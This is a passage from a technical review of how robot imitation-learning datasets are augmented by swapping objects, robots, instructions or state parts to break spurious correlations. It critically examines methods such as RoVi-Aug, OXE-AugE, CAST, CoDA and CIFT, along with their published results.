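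A segmentation model first cut the fruit out of the opening frame of every episode to build a library of cut-outs. The software then erased the target from each image, and an inpainting model filled the hole. Finally, the software pasted the other fruit where the target had been and put the original fruit elsewhere as a distractor, so that there was more than one fruit to choose from. After these edits, the recorded arm moves to a watermelon on the yellow cloth, so the instruction has to name the watermelon.

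In the test, both fruits were on the table and the instruction named the one that had not previously appeared in that scene. The edits lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. The researchers applied the same procedure to 242 successful episodes from the Bridge and RT-1 scenes in the SIMPLER simulator, where the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68.

These scores measure which task the robot attempted, not whether it succeeded. Xing and colleagues chose this measure because precise segmentation and inpainting were difficult across different robots and backgrounds. The success rate might well have been low, since the edited images show a watermelon while the recorded gripper closes on a banana.

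The procedure also allows a simpler explanation for the lower scores. As Xing and colleagues describe it, the watermelon is the target in every edited image of the yellow cloth that contains both fruits. A policy could learn to take whichever fruit is new to the scene, and would then pass the crossed test without using the instruction. Asking for the banana on the yellow cloth with both fruits present would expose this rule, but they report no such trial. An editor could prevent the policy from learning the rule by also making copies in which the original fruit remains the target and the added fruit is the distractor.

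### Replacing the robot

In pooled datasets, the robot's appearance can indicate the task. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram et al., 2025) reports that four types of robot account for over 85% of the real demonstrations in OXE, and that most OXE sub-datasets each come from one robot in one fixed environment. Recording every task with every robot would be very expensive, so researchers paint a different robot into the existing images.

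*RoVi-Aug* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) swaps the robot arm in demonstration images using a chain of learned models. A segmentation model, fine-tuned on simulated pictures of robots, marks the pixels of the original arm. A diffusion model, trained on pairs of simulated images that show two robots in matching poses, turns the cut-out arm into another arm with its gripper in the same pose. A video inpainting model fills in the background behind the original arm, and the software pastes the new arm on top with its brightness randomly altered. ZeroNVS can then change the camera view.

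The recorded actions remain usable because they describe the gripper's movement rather than joint angles. "Forward 2 cm" is the same movement for both arms once their coordinate systems are aligned. Reusing the actions also requires grippers of similar shape, since a five-fingered hand would need a different grasp.

Chen and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations per task on one robot and ran ten trials on another, for which they had no demonstrations. They compared RoVi-Aug with Mirage, an earlier method that edits the camera images while the robot is working so that they always show the robot from the policy's training data.

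| Task | Recorded on | Tested on | No augmentation | Mirage | RoVi-Aug, robot replacement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Franka | UR5 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Put a toy tiger in a bowl | Franka | UR5 | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Stack cups | Franka | UR5 | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Sweep a cloth aside | UR5 | Franka | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Move the tiger between bowls | UR5 | Franka | 40% | 70% | 80% |

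The two methods did about equally well on average (74% for Mirage and 76% for RoVi-Aug). RoVi-Aug needs no calibrated cameras and no editing while the robot works, and it allows further training. After training on five real demonstrations from the new robot, the average rose to 92%, compared with 32% for policies trained without the edited data. Without the random changes in brightness, the average fell to 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that these changes stop the policy from overfitting to the simulated lighting on the generated arms.

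Training on shifted camera views made the policy more reliable after the camera moved but less reliable from the original position. On the Franka, a policy that put the tiger in the bowl every time from the original camera position failed every time after the camera moved 10 cm and turned 20 degrees. Training with views shifted by up to 25 cm, drawn anew for each frame, raised success to 80% at that new position and gave 50% after a move of 25 cm and 35 degrees, but lowered success to 90% at the original position. With shifts of up to 40 cm, which leave fewer training images near any given viewpoint, the policy did no better at the two moved positions and fell to 80% at the original one.

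Chen and colleagues come close to a crossed test of robot and task. They pooled Franka demonstrations of putting the tiger in a bowl with UR5 demonstrations of moving it between bowls, and added edited versions with the robots swapped. The policy succeeded in 80% of trials on each of the two recorded combinations, and in 60% (Franka, between bowls) and 70% (UR5, into a bowl) on the combinations that nobody had demonstrated. They report no result for the pooled data without the swapped versions, so it is unclear how strongly a policy would otherwise have tied the task to the robot. The scenes also differ in the number of bowls, so a policy could identify the task without looking at the robot.

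### OXE-AugE: the same replacement for millions of recordings

RoVi-Aug needs a separate diffusion model for each pair of robots, which becomes impractical with many robots. Ji and colleagues instead use a simulator to draw the new arm. They had to find the old arm in recordings with undocumented camera positions. A learned mask fits the image but is often inaccurate near the gripper, while a mask rendered from a 3D model has the right shape but may be in the wrong place. Their software moves the rendered mask to where it overlaps most with the learned one, discards learned-mask pixels too far from the rendered mask's edge, and merges the two masks.

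A video inpainting model then removes the arm, and the simulator moves a different robot's gripper along the recorded path. A small arm may not reach every point, so the software shifts the robot's base until the gripper stays within 1 cm of the path. If no position works, it drops the recording. Adding another robot requires only its 3D model. Processing a 50-frame clip takes about 25 seconds per robot.

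Ji and colleagues applied this to 16 OXE datasets and nine robots, producing over 4.4 million demonstrations. They then fine-tuned two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and tested them on four tasks in the style of the Bridge data, which came from a WidowX arm with a black gripper. The test robot was a Franka arm with either its standard white gripper or a modified gripper that had coloured pads and was not in the training data. Fine-tuning on the full set of robots raised average success by 24% for OpenVLA-OFT and 45% for π0, compared with fine-tuning on the unedited Bridge data. With the modified gripper, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 75% of the time and π0 82%, over 40 trials each.

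When Ji and colleagues used RoVi-Aug's diffusion models to draw the robots, success was 27–30% lower, and some of the generated grippers were visibly out of place. This is a good reason to prefer a simulator for drawing the gripper. But the simulator-based software pastes the arm onto a flat image and doesn't accurately model which objects should hide parts of it.

In simulation, policies trained on Franka demonstrations and several replacement robots also did better on a robot left out of training than policies trained with just one replacement. They were more robust on the Franka too when the researchers changed the lighting or covered parts of the image with black rectangles. Ji and colleagues suggest that varying the arm makes the policy attend to the gripper's position relative to the object.

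After the edits, the robot is only a weak clue to the source dataset, but the background still identifies it. Bridge's backgrounds appear only with Bridge's instructions, so a policy could still use the background to choose the task.

### New instructions for old images

The editor can also keep the image and change the instruction and action. In the cup example, the editor would take a frame with the blue cloth, change the instruction to "right tray", and replace the recorded action with one that goes right. This requires no image generator, but it does require a source for the new action.

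*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, simpler policy to generate actions for new instructions. Its main experiments use wheeled robots that drive through buildings and parks. Software cuts each recorded drive into short segments and labels each segment with a command that matches the robot's movement, such as "turn left", "go forward" or "stop". A small network, called the atomic policy, learns to carry out these commands from the camera image. It can hardly ignore the commands, because the same image can precede a left or a right turn.

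A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the image from the boundary between two segments. It generates a new instruction for something else the robot could have done there, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with the matching simple command. The atomic policy turns the command into eight steps of movement. The image, the new instruction and these steps form a new training example.

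The purpose is to make the instruction informative even when the policy has seen the image. Write a for the action, l for the instruction, o for the image and c for the simple command. Since c depends only on the action, it can't contain more information about the instruction than the action does. This gives

I(a; l | o) ≥ I(c; l | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | l, o).

The first term on the right is large if the same image occurs with many different commands, and the second is small if the instruction determines which command is correct. The left-hand side is zero for the original cup recordings and is 1 bit if every image appears equally often with "left tray" and "right tray", each with the matching action.

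Glossop and colleagues had 11 people check 440 labels. About 70% of the counterfactual labels were correct, and a common error was a movement that would probably have ended in a collision. They still trained a VLA on 86,000 counterfactual movements alongside ordinary labelled recordings. On 27 instructions in three real environments, adding the counterfactual examples raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Without them, the model mostly drove sensibly but largely did not follow instructions.

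For a robot arm, 500,000 new instructions and actions were generated from the 60,000 Bridge recordings. If the recorded task was to put the corn in a pot and the scene also contained a plate, the new instruction could be to put the corn on the plate. The actions came from an existing policy that follows commands for parts of a task, such as "move the corn to the plate". On six real tasks with distractor objects, the success rate again rose by 27 points, about doubling. The policy trained without counterfactual examples often wavered between two plausible goals. Without distractors the two policies performed similarly, which is strong evidence that the gain came from using the instruction and not from better motor control.

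The quality of the labels depends on the policy that produces the actions, and any shortcut that policy has learned will carry over into the new data. The new data also has no images of what the robot would have seen after the new turn, so the VLA learns how to begin the alternative but gets no examples of finishing it. When a person walked in front of the wheeled robot, success fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and to 43% at night, often because the robot avoided the person and then did not return to its task. Glossop and colleagues name the missing images and the model's slow reactions as possible causes.

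### Swapping parts of the state

Some robots and most simulators represent a scene as a list of numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and each object. Swapping then only requires copying numbers, without segmenting or painting images. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) developed CoDA for this kind of data in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. They wanted to make better use of limited data in reinforcement learning, but the same swaps can break spurious correlations.

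CoDA works with transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Two objects that can collide still move independently most of the time, like billiard balls on opposite sides of a table. If they don't affect each other during a step, CoDA can combine one object's movement from one recording with the other's from a different one. With n transitions that each split into m independent parts, this gives up to nᵐ combinations.

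For example, let a gripper and a cup be points on a line, with positions in centimetres. The action always moves the gripper 5 cm to the right, and the gripper pushes the cup along if the two meet.

| Gripper from | Cup from | Gripper moves | Cup moves | Physically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 → 15 | 52 → 52 | yes, recorded |
| B | B | 50 → 55 | 80 → 80 | yes, recorded |
| C | C | 28 → 33 | 30 → 33 | yes, recorded: the gripper pushes the cup |
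| A | B | 10 → 15 | 80 → 80 | yes |
| B | A | 50 → 55 | 52 → 52 | no: the gripper would push the cup to 55 |
| A | C | 10 → 15 | 30 → 33 | no: the cup moves although nothing touches it |

The last two rows fail in different ways. The gripper and the cup are far apart in both recordings A and B, but combining B's gripper with A's cup brings them together. The recorded cup position is then wrong because the gripper would have pushed the cup. In recording C, the cup moves only because the gripper pushes it, so its movement has no cause without that gripper.

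CoDA therefore checks for interactions in both source transitions and in the result, and rejects the swap if it finds any. In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent. That rule gives the right answer for every swap in the table. In other experiments, they trained a neural network to predict the next state and used its attention pattern to infer which parts of the state affected each other.

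In a version of Pong whose state consists of two paddles and a ball, an agent trained on 50,000 recorded transitions succeeded 22.8% of the time. Adding an equal number of swapped transitions raised this to 66.6%. With 250,000 recorded transitions, the gain was smaller, from 78.2% to 85.0%.

A physically possible swap can still produce a bad demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator in recording A was reaching for the cup, and the swap puts the cup at 2 cm, behind the gripper. Nothing collides, but the gripper now moves away from the cup. Reinforcement learning can use this transition because it recalculates the reward, so the agent can learn that the move was poor, but behavioural cloning would copy the move. For demonstrations, the swap must therefore preserve everything that determined the action, not just everything the gripper touched.

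Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, apply swapping directly to causal confusion. In their example, a robot always opens a microwave before it slides open a cabinet, so it may fail to open the cabinet when the microwave is closed. Their method copies a closed microwave from another moment into the cabinet recording. To find out which objects it can safely swap, it estimates how much the action affects each object j in the current state s:

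C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s),

where S′_j is the object's next state and A is the action. If the value is below a threshold, the method may exchange the object. A cup that the gripper is about to reach would also pass this test, because the current action doesn't move it yet. The method can require an object to remain unaffected over a longer period, which would exclude the cup if the period is long enough.

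The method assumes that objects rarely affect one another, and it skips CoDA's final check. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the new transitions may be impossible. *RoCoDA* (2024) handles changing dependencies by dividing a robot demonstration into subtasks, each with its own causal graph. It then combines object states from different demonstrations but keeps interdependent states together.

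Swapping can do harm if the parts assumed to be independent are not. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built eight simulated driving and manipulation tasks with a spurious correlation in training that changed at test time. In one task, traffic during training was heavy by day and light by night. They scaled the rewards so that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm scored 1 under training conditions. Under the changed conditions, that algorithm averaged 0.40 across the eight tasks, while MoCoDA, which swaps components according to an approximate causal graph, averaged 0.25. MoCoDA also did worse under training conditions, scoring 0.65.

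Ding and colleagues' own method averaged 0.91 in the changed conditions. It replaces one number in the state with the value from another sample, which is chosen to differ as much as possible in that number and as little as possible in the others. It then uses a learned causal model to predict the next state and the reward, instead of copying the recorded outcome. They acknowledge that the replacement sometimes breaks a real causal link. Performance stayed good when they altered between 20% and 70% of the data but dropped sharply above 80%, even under training conditions. They tested the method only on short lists of state variables, and a camera image would first have to be separated into such variables.

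## How augmentation creates new shortcuts and corrupts the training signal

Edited demonstrations can also do damage. Giving each task its own camera viewpoint, as described earlier, added variety but strengthened the shortcut. Even edits that don't depend on the task can fail in four ways. They can make the recorded action wrong, use a mask that erases or distorts something the task needs, leave traces that become a cue, or crowd out the more precise real recordings. The distinction matters because a change that prevents one of these failures can make another worse.

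### Actions that no longer fit the picture

Suppose the generator redraws the cup 2 cm to the left, but the recorded arm still closes its gripper at the old position. If half of the demonstrations contain this error and the policy can't tell which half, training on squared error teaches it to aim 1 cm to the right of every cup. In general, it misses by p × d, where p is the share of edited data and d is the average displacement. Errors in random directions largely cancel out, so a small consistent error can do more harm than a larger scattered one. Diffusion Policy can represent several possible actions, so it would sometimes reach for the cup and sometimes reach beside it, rather than averaging the two.

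*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that preserve the recorded actions, methods that transform the actions and execute them, and methods that infer actions from generated images. Executing the transformed actions gives the best protection, because software can discard failed attempts. Inferring actions adds the errors of the model that infers them. Preserving the recorded actions takes the least work, but it works only if the edit doesn't change the relevant geometry. *R2RDreamer* (2026) moves objects to new positions, so it can't keep the recorded actions unchanged. It edits an explicit 3D version of the scene to keep the action labels consistent, then uses a video model to repair the masked parts of the image.

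Kim and colleagues kept the actions unchanged and checked how much of the geometry their redrawing preserved. The edges in original and redrawn frames had a correlation of 0.80 for the fixed camera and 0.70 for the wrist camera, compared with 0.96 between neighbouring recorded frames and 0.30 between unrelated wrist frames. These results suggest that the general layout stayed intact, but a correlation over the whole image can't show whether the fingertips are in the right place to within a few millimetres.

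The harm from wrong actions is easier to measure when researchers introduce them on purpose. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies to push a T-shaped block to a target position. For part of the study they used two simulators, with one standing in for the real world. They combined 50 demonstrations from the stand-in with 2,000 from the other simulator and put errors only into the 2,000. In some versions of the 2,000, the block was pushed to a goal up to 10 cm from the correct one. Other versions had the wrong centre of mass for the block, or different colours or camera positions.

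Success was sensitive to wrong goals and wrong physics, and least sensitive to a shift in colours. Removing even the ordinary difference in physics between the two simulators made the policy do 15.5% better. The comparison is loose, because there is no common unit for a wrong colour and a wrong centre of mass. It still suggests that getting positions right should take priority over surface appearance when editing demonstrations.

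### Masks that remove what the task needs

A mask protects only the objects someone listed, so the image editor can erase others that affected the robot's motion. Suppose a box stands between the arm and the cup, and the recorded arm goes around it. If the mask covers only the arm, the cup and the trays, the editor paints over the box, and the image no longer shows why the arm takes a detour. The policy then has to predict the detour from something else in the image, which could create a new shortcut.

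The robot replacements in RoVi-Aug show what happens when the mask or the generator is inaccurate. Chen and colleagues found four kinds of artefact in its images:

- The light on the generated arm doesn't match the scene, because the generator learned from simulated pictures.
- The segmentation model marks too much or too little, particularly when an object hides part of the arm or the gripper is holding something.
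- The arm's posture changes from frame to frame, since several sets of joint angles can put the gripper in the same place.
- The arm comes out too thick or too thin, or the gripper is slightly out of position.

Masking errors can also cause generation errors. The generator's training images never showed an object in the gripper, so if a mask wrongly includes the cup, the generator can distort the gripper or invent part of it. This happens around the moment of contact, when accurate images matter most to the policy.

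The lighting problem had the clearest effect. Without the random brightness changes, success fell from 100% to 40% for sweeping a cloth aside and from 30% to 10% for stacking cups, but stayed at 90% for opening a drawer. The changes in posture seemed to do little harm, perhaps because the policy receives only two time steps at once.

Chen and colleagues attribute RoVi-Aug's weakness on precise tasks to the misplaced gripper. RoVi-Aug stacked cups in two fewer trials out of ten than Mirage, which places its gripper using an exact 3D model and a calibrated camera. That gap could easily be chance, but the explanation is plausible. Real data did help. After fine-tuning on 10 demonstrations from the new robot, the policy stacked cups 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a policy that had never trained on the edited images.

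An edit can hurt a policy even when the mask is accurate. When Teoh and colleagues put random textures on a cup, their policy got worse at picking up ordinary cups, probably because the textures hid the shading that shows a cup's shape.

### Traces of editing as a cue

Edited images usually differ from real ones in small ways, such as a blur or a rim around the cup. The discussion of the cup and the cloth below is based on reasoning, not on an experimental result.

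Suppose half of the training images are originals, with blue cloth for the left tray and bare wood for the right. The other half are edited copies with a random choice of the two tables. Over the whole dataset, this leaves only 0.19 bits of mutual information between table and task, as calculated earlier. Now suppose the policy can tell edited images from real ones. Among the real images, the table still predicts the task perfectly. Among the edited ones, it predicts nothing. If g stands for an image's origin, real or edited, then

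I(table; task | g) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

A policy that can distinguish real images from edited ones could fit every demonstration by relying on the table in real images and on the instruction in edited ones. During deployment it receives only real images, so it would always rely on the table, just as it would have without the augmentation.

The same calculation changes the ranking of the edits considered earlier:

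| Training data | Link between table and task, origin ignored | Link, origin known |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half originals, half with a random choice of the two tables | 0.19 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Half originals, half with the other table | 0 | 1 bit |
| Half originals, half with new backgrounds | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Edited images only, random choice of the two tables | 0 | 0 |

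Giving each demonstration one copy with the other table is the worst of these edits if the policy can detect editing, even though it looked the most efficient. Blue cloth goes with "left" in every real image and "right" in every edited one, so the policy could fit all the data without using the instruction.

A crossed test has to use real camera images to reveal a policy that follows the table only in real images. That policy would pass the test on edited images, so a large difference between the two results would be a sign that it relies on traces of the editing.

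Policies can pick up the difference between real and synthetic data. In the real-robot part of their study, Wei and colleagues trained policies on both real and simulated demonstrations, then tested them with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations. The probes identified the source of the data 100% of the time from the encoded observation and 74% to 93% of the time from the last layer before the action. That alone doesn't show that the policies used the visual difference, because the actions also differed between the two sources. People had steered the real demonstrations, while a planner had generated the simulated ones.

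A finding by Wei and colleagues is closer to the worry about the cloth. They took one policy trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones, ran it on the real robot, and looked for the training examples most similar to each of its actions. Most of them were real. If policies generally rely on real examples when they see real images, then a cue that works in all the real examples is a problem, no matter how many edited examples are added.

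### A direct test with birds and dogs

No robot experiment described here tests a policy for this split between real and edited images, but Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, tested the idea in image classification. They prove that if a dataset links a class to an irrelevant factor, adding synthetic images cannot make the class independent of the combination of that factor and the image's origin (real or synthetic). Adding images leaves the real ones unchanged, so the link remains among them. The theorem describes the data and doesn't show that a network will exploit the link.

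One of their datasets shows landbirds and waterbirds mostly against matching backgrounds, and similarly links small and big dogs to indoor and outdoor scenes. The researchers generated extra pictures with Stable Diffusion and compared three ways of using them. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of animal and background, averaged over several strengths of the link between the two.

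| Training | Worst combination, real images | Worst combination, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | not given |
| Real plus synthetic images of all combinations equally | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Real plus synthetic images that fill up the rare combinations | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Synthetic images of all combinations first, then real ones | 72.6% | 89.2% |

The second row resembles the edits with random tables. Accuracy was 80.7% on synthetic images and only 48.9% on real ones, as expected if the network relies on the animal in synthetic images and on the background in real ones. But synthetic images may simply be easier to classify, since the last row also shows a gap.

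Filling up the rare combinations resembles swapping the tables. If the networks had fully used the traces, this should have worked no better than training on real images alone, but it nearly doubled the accuracy on the worst combination. So the table of bits above gives a worst case, and real networks seem to use the traces only partly, if at all.

Qraitem and colleagues recommend training on balanced synthetic images first and then on real ones, so that no stage contains both. This gave the best results, but it may not work for the cup. The second stage would use recordings in which the cloth predicts the tray perfectly, and Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that a network can relearn the link during that stage. They suggest adding a method that gives rare combinations more weight, but the cup recordings contain none. In the pushing task, Wei and colleagues found that mixing simulated and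 real data worked better than training on simulated data first and then real data, though their data had no shortcut to remove.

### Passing every image through the same editor

The team could also make the traces useless by running all the demonstrations through the editor, including those that keep their original table, and dropping the unedited recordings. Every training image would then contain traces, and table and task would be uncorrelated whether or not the policy detects editing.

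When the robot is deployed, its camera images have no such traces and therefore look unlike anything in training. Kim and colleagues' results suggest how much this can hurt performance. Training on redrawn demonstrations alone lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 77.0%, and the drop varied by task. The policy still succeeded 91.6% of the time on one group of tasks, but only 55.2% on the group with the longest tasks, compared with 92.2% for the policy trained on the originals.

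The robot could also run its live camera images through the editor, as Mirage does with a renderer. Video diffusion is currently too slow for this. MVAug, a generator described below, takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card to produce 71 seconds of video.

A less drastic option is to make the traces harder to detect. Kim and colleagues noticed that their generated frames were blurrier than the recorded ones and worried that the blur would distinguish the two halves of the training data. They added a video-sharpening network, which raised a standard measure of sharpness by a factor of 2.67 for the fixed camera and 2.19 for the wrist camera, matching the recordings. A network trained on the data might still detect other traces.

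Recording a few real demonstrations with the other table would also help. If 5% of the real images contradict the cloth rule, the link among real images drops from 1 bit to 0.71, and a policy can no longer fit all of them by following the table. Because some real images would then contradict the rule as the edited ones do, the editing traces would no longer mark off a set of images in which the shortcut always works.

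Hiding the traces does not always help. Wei and colleagues made the images from two simulators look identical, which raised the success rate when the physics also matched but lowered it when the physics differed. With different physics, the simulators required different actions, so the policy needed to know which simulator it was in. Adding a label identifying the simulator restored the success rate.

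The same should hold for editing. If a generator consistently draws the cup 2 cm out of place, a policy that recognises edited images can keep that error out of its behaviour on real ones. If the traces of editing are removed, the policy can't tell the two apart, and the error affects its behaviour on both. Developers should therefore make sure the actions are correct for the edited images before trying to make those images indistinguishable from real ones.

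### Training with the known origin of each pixel

The editing software knows which pixels it changed, and ordinary training throws that information away. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, put it into the training loss. For an image x from a generative editor, with correct class y, the loss is

L = L_cls + α ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖².

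L_cls is the usual classification loss, and f_y(x) is the network's score for the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓ f_y(x) measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change that score. The mask M is 1 where the pixel is original and 0 where the editor altered it, so the second term penalizes the network for responding to altered pixels, with strength set by α. To find M, the software compares the image before and after editing and sets M to 0 at the pixels that changed most.

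The linear model from the cup example shows why this helps. Its output is ω₁u + ω₂v, where u is the instruction and v is the table. The gradient with respect to the table is ω₂, so the penalty becomes αω₂². Many pairs of weights fit the original cup recordings perfectly, but only ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 0 also make the penalty zero. The model therefore learns the right rule even though the cloth predicts the correct action in every demonstration. The information missing from the demonstrations comes from whoever decided that the table was safe to edit.

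Nagano and colleagues tested the method on bird pictures in which the background is a misleading cue. Accuracy was 62.2% without editing, 71.4% with edited images, and 80.7% with edited images and the penalty. On two other image datasets, where the background is less strongly linked to the label, the penalty added less than a point. The penalty also worked with inaccurate masks, as growing or shrinking the protected region by 30% lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. In a separate task, locating birds in images made by combining two photographs, a random mask gave worse results than no penalty, so the gain there was due to knowing where each pixel came from.

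These experiments did not involve robots, and the method has a gap that matters for the cup. A gradient describes only small changes, so a policy that follows the table in real images but ignores it in edited ones could have a gradient near zero on every altered pixel of the edited images and avoid the penalty. Applying the penalty to the original images as well would close this gap, and this is possible because the mask comes from comparing each original with its copy. A robot also sometimes needs to respond to the background. A policy trained to ignore everything outside the mask might ignore a person's hand reaching into the scene.

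### How much edited data to use

Even good edited images are usually less exact than recordings, so training on too many of them could teach a robot less precise motions. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Coherent Information Fidelity Tuning (CIFT), the best-known attempt to calculate in advance how many edited images to include.

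CIFT's generator, MVAug, is a video diffusion model that edits several camera views together. An image editor first changes one frame from the main camera according to a prompt, such as new lighting or a grass background. MVAug then uses this frame, the original videos and their edges to generate new videos with the same motion. Most of its layers process each view separately, but every third layer combines information from all views to keep them consistent. MVAug processes a recording in pieces of 25 frames and uses the last four frames of one piece to start the next.

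To choose the amount of generated video, CIFT calculates a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for each candidate mixture before training any policy. A pretrained image network converts every frame into a list of numbers f. The method finds the direction w₁ along which these lists vary most and calculates

SNR = |mean of f·w₁| / standard deviation of f·w₁.

Tong and colleagues interpret the mean as the task's consistent content and the standard deviation as irrelevant variation. They call the mixture with the lowest SNR the "decoherence point". CIFT picks the mixture with the highest SNR before that point.

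To test the measure, they fine-tuned the VLA π0 to fold clothes with two arms, using different ratios of real to generated data. They then compared each policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones on held-out videos, without running the robot. The robustness score combines the errors on familiar (ID) and restyled (OOD) videos:

score = 100 × (1 − OOD error / OOD error without generated data) × (ID error without generated data / ID error).

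If the first bracket is negative, the score is zero.

| Real : generated | SNR | OOD error | ID error | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 0.142 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| 1 : 1 (CIFT's choice) | 0.217 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 56 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.164 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 60 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.010 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 | 37 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.059 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 54 |
| 1 : 5 | 0.145 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 42 |

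The SNR does reach its minimum at 1:3, where the score drops. Tong and colleagues describe this as a predictable phase transition, beyond which more synthetic data makes training unstable. But the score recovers to 54 at 1:4, so the table shows a dip rather than a threshold. CIFT's chosen ratio, 1:1, scored 56, slightly below the best score of 60. The correlation between SNR and score is only 0.14 across all six mixtures. It rises to 0.62 without the first row, where the score is zero by definition, but that leaves only five points.

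The dip could simply be the result of one bad training run, since the table gives only one result per ratio. The generated videos also came from five different prompts. If each step up in ratio added videos from another prompt, the style of the new videos could matter more than their number.

There is little reason to expect the measure to forecast well. Its formula doesn't include actions or instructions, so it can't distinguish a moving cup from a changing background. If real and generated frames lie on opposite sides of zero along w₁, their means cancel at some ratio of real to generated frames and the SNR collapses, regardless of what the policy could have learned from them.

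The problem is clearer in a second task, picking up a toy, where the SNR was 0.294 with no generated data, 0.198 at 1:1, and lower still at every other ratio. Following the rule as written would therefore have meant using no augmentation.

Augmentation greatly improved success rates on the robot. Each cell below gives the rate over 20 trials, first for real data alone and then for the mixed data.

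| Policy and task | Original setup | New lighting | Distractors | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pick up a toy | 40% → 70% | 35% → 70% | 30% → 65% | 5% → 85% | 5% → 85% |
| π0, fold clothes | 60% → 80% | 50% → 80% | 45% → 75% | 10% → 85% | 10% → 85% |
| Diffusion Policy, pick up a toy | 55% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 85% | 0% → 85% |

With the toy on new backgrounds, π0 went from 1 success in 20 to 17, a change far too large to be chance. These results are good evidence that MVAug's videos help, but they provide little evidence about the rule for choosing the ratio, because the robot never ran a policy trained on any other mixture. They also don't test whether the videos remove a shortcut, since each policy learned only one task.

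The robot results also cast doubt on the robustness score. For folding clothes, the ID error in the offline test rose by about 70% at CIFT's chosen ratio, which the score counts as a loss of precision. But the robot's success rate in the original setup rose from 60% to 80%. With 20 trials each, that improvement could be chance, but the trials show no sign of the loss that the offline error seemed to predict. Offline error can rise without reducing success because a policy can deviate from the recorded motion and still fold the shirt.

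Other experiments don't support a universal limit near 1:3 either. On the real robot, Wei and colleagues mixed 50 real demonstrations with up to 2,000 simulated ones, a ratio of 1:40. The best mixture raised success from 10 to 19 of 20 trials. With 10 real demonstrations, success rose from 2 to 14. With 150, the policy succeeded every time even without simulated data. Simulated demonstrations contain new motions as well as new images, so they may remain useful in larger amounts than edited copies do.

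Wei and colleagues also separate two quantities that a ratio such as 1:3 can confuse: how much synthetic data exists and how often training uses it. They draw each training example from the real data with probability α and from the simulated data otherwise, which gives the loss

L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim.

A team can therefore generate many edited copies and still give the real recordings half the weight. Kim and colleagues used this weighting in the mixture that matched training on originals alone, and in that mixture the policy saw each recorded moment less than half as often. In the pushing experiments, the best α depended on the amount of data, and performance fell abruptly as α approached zero, so even a small share of real data was valuable. In an unmatched comparison, Tandon and colleagues had mixed results with a higher share of edited data. For now, the dependable way to choose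 the share is to train policies at a few values of α and test them on the robot, including a crossed test with real images.

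## Showing the policy objects instead of whole scenes

Object-centric methods change the form in which the policy receives each image but keep the demonstrations the same. A vision network usually converts an image into one list of numbers for the whole scene (global features) or one list for each small patch (dense features). *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) argues that both kinds of features mix objects with their surroundings, so the policy has to learn to separate them using only the demonstrations. An object-centric network outputs one list per object. For the cup recordings, the policy would receive separate lists for the arm, the cup, each tray and the cloth. It could then ignore the cloth's list, and replacing the cloth would not change the other lists.

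The policy can still rely on the cloth, though, because the cloth's list is part of the input and predicts the tray perfectly in the original recordings. Splitting the image adds no information about which parts matter. At best it makes the right rule easier to learn, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### How slot attention finds objects

Many object-centric networks use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It needs no labelled objects. A vision network first produces a list of features xᵢ for each patch i of the image. The module also has a fixed number of slots, s₁ to s_K, which start as random lists. It then divides each patch among the slots according to how well they match:

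A_ij = exp(k(xᵢ)·q(s_j)/√D) / Σ_l exp(k(xᵢ)·q(s_l)/√D).

Here k and q are learned linear maps into a space with D dimensions. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1 and one slot can gain a patch only if others lose it. This is why researchers say that the slots compete. The module next computes a weighted mean of the patches for each slot,

u_j = Σᵢ A_ij v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ A_ij,

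where v is another learned map. A small recurrent network combines u_j with the slot's old value to give the new one, and the process repeats, typically three times.

An example image has four patches with one feature each. The two cup patches have the values 2 and 3, and the two cloth patches have −2 and −3. Slot A starts at 0.5 and slot B at −0.1. The example omits the learned maps and the recurrent network to keep the arithmetic short, so each slot moves to its weighted mean.

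| | Feature | Slot A's share, round 1 | Slot A's share, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup patch | 2 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Cup patch | 3 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Cloth patch | −2 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Cloth patch | −3 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
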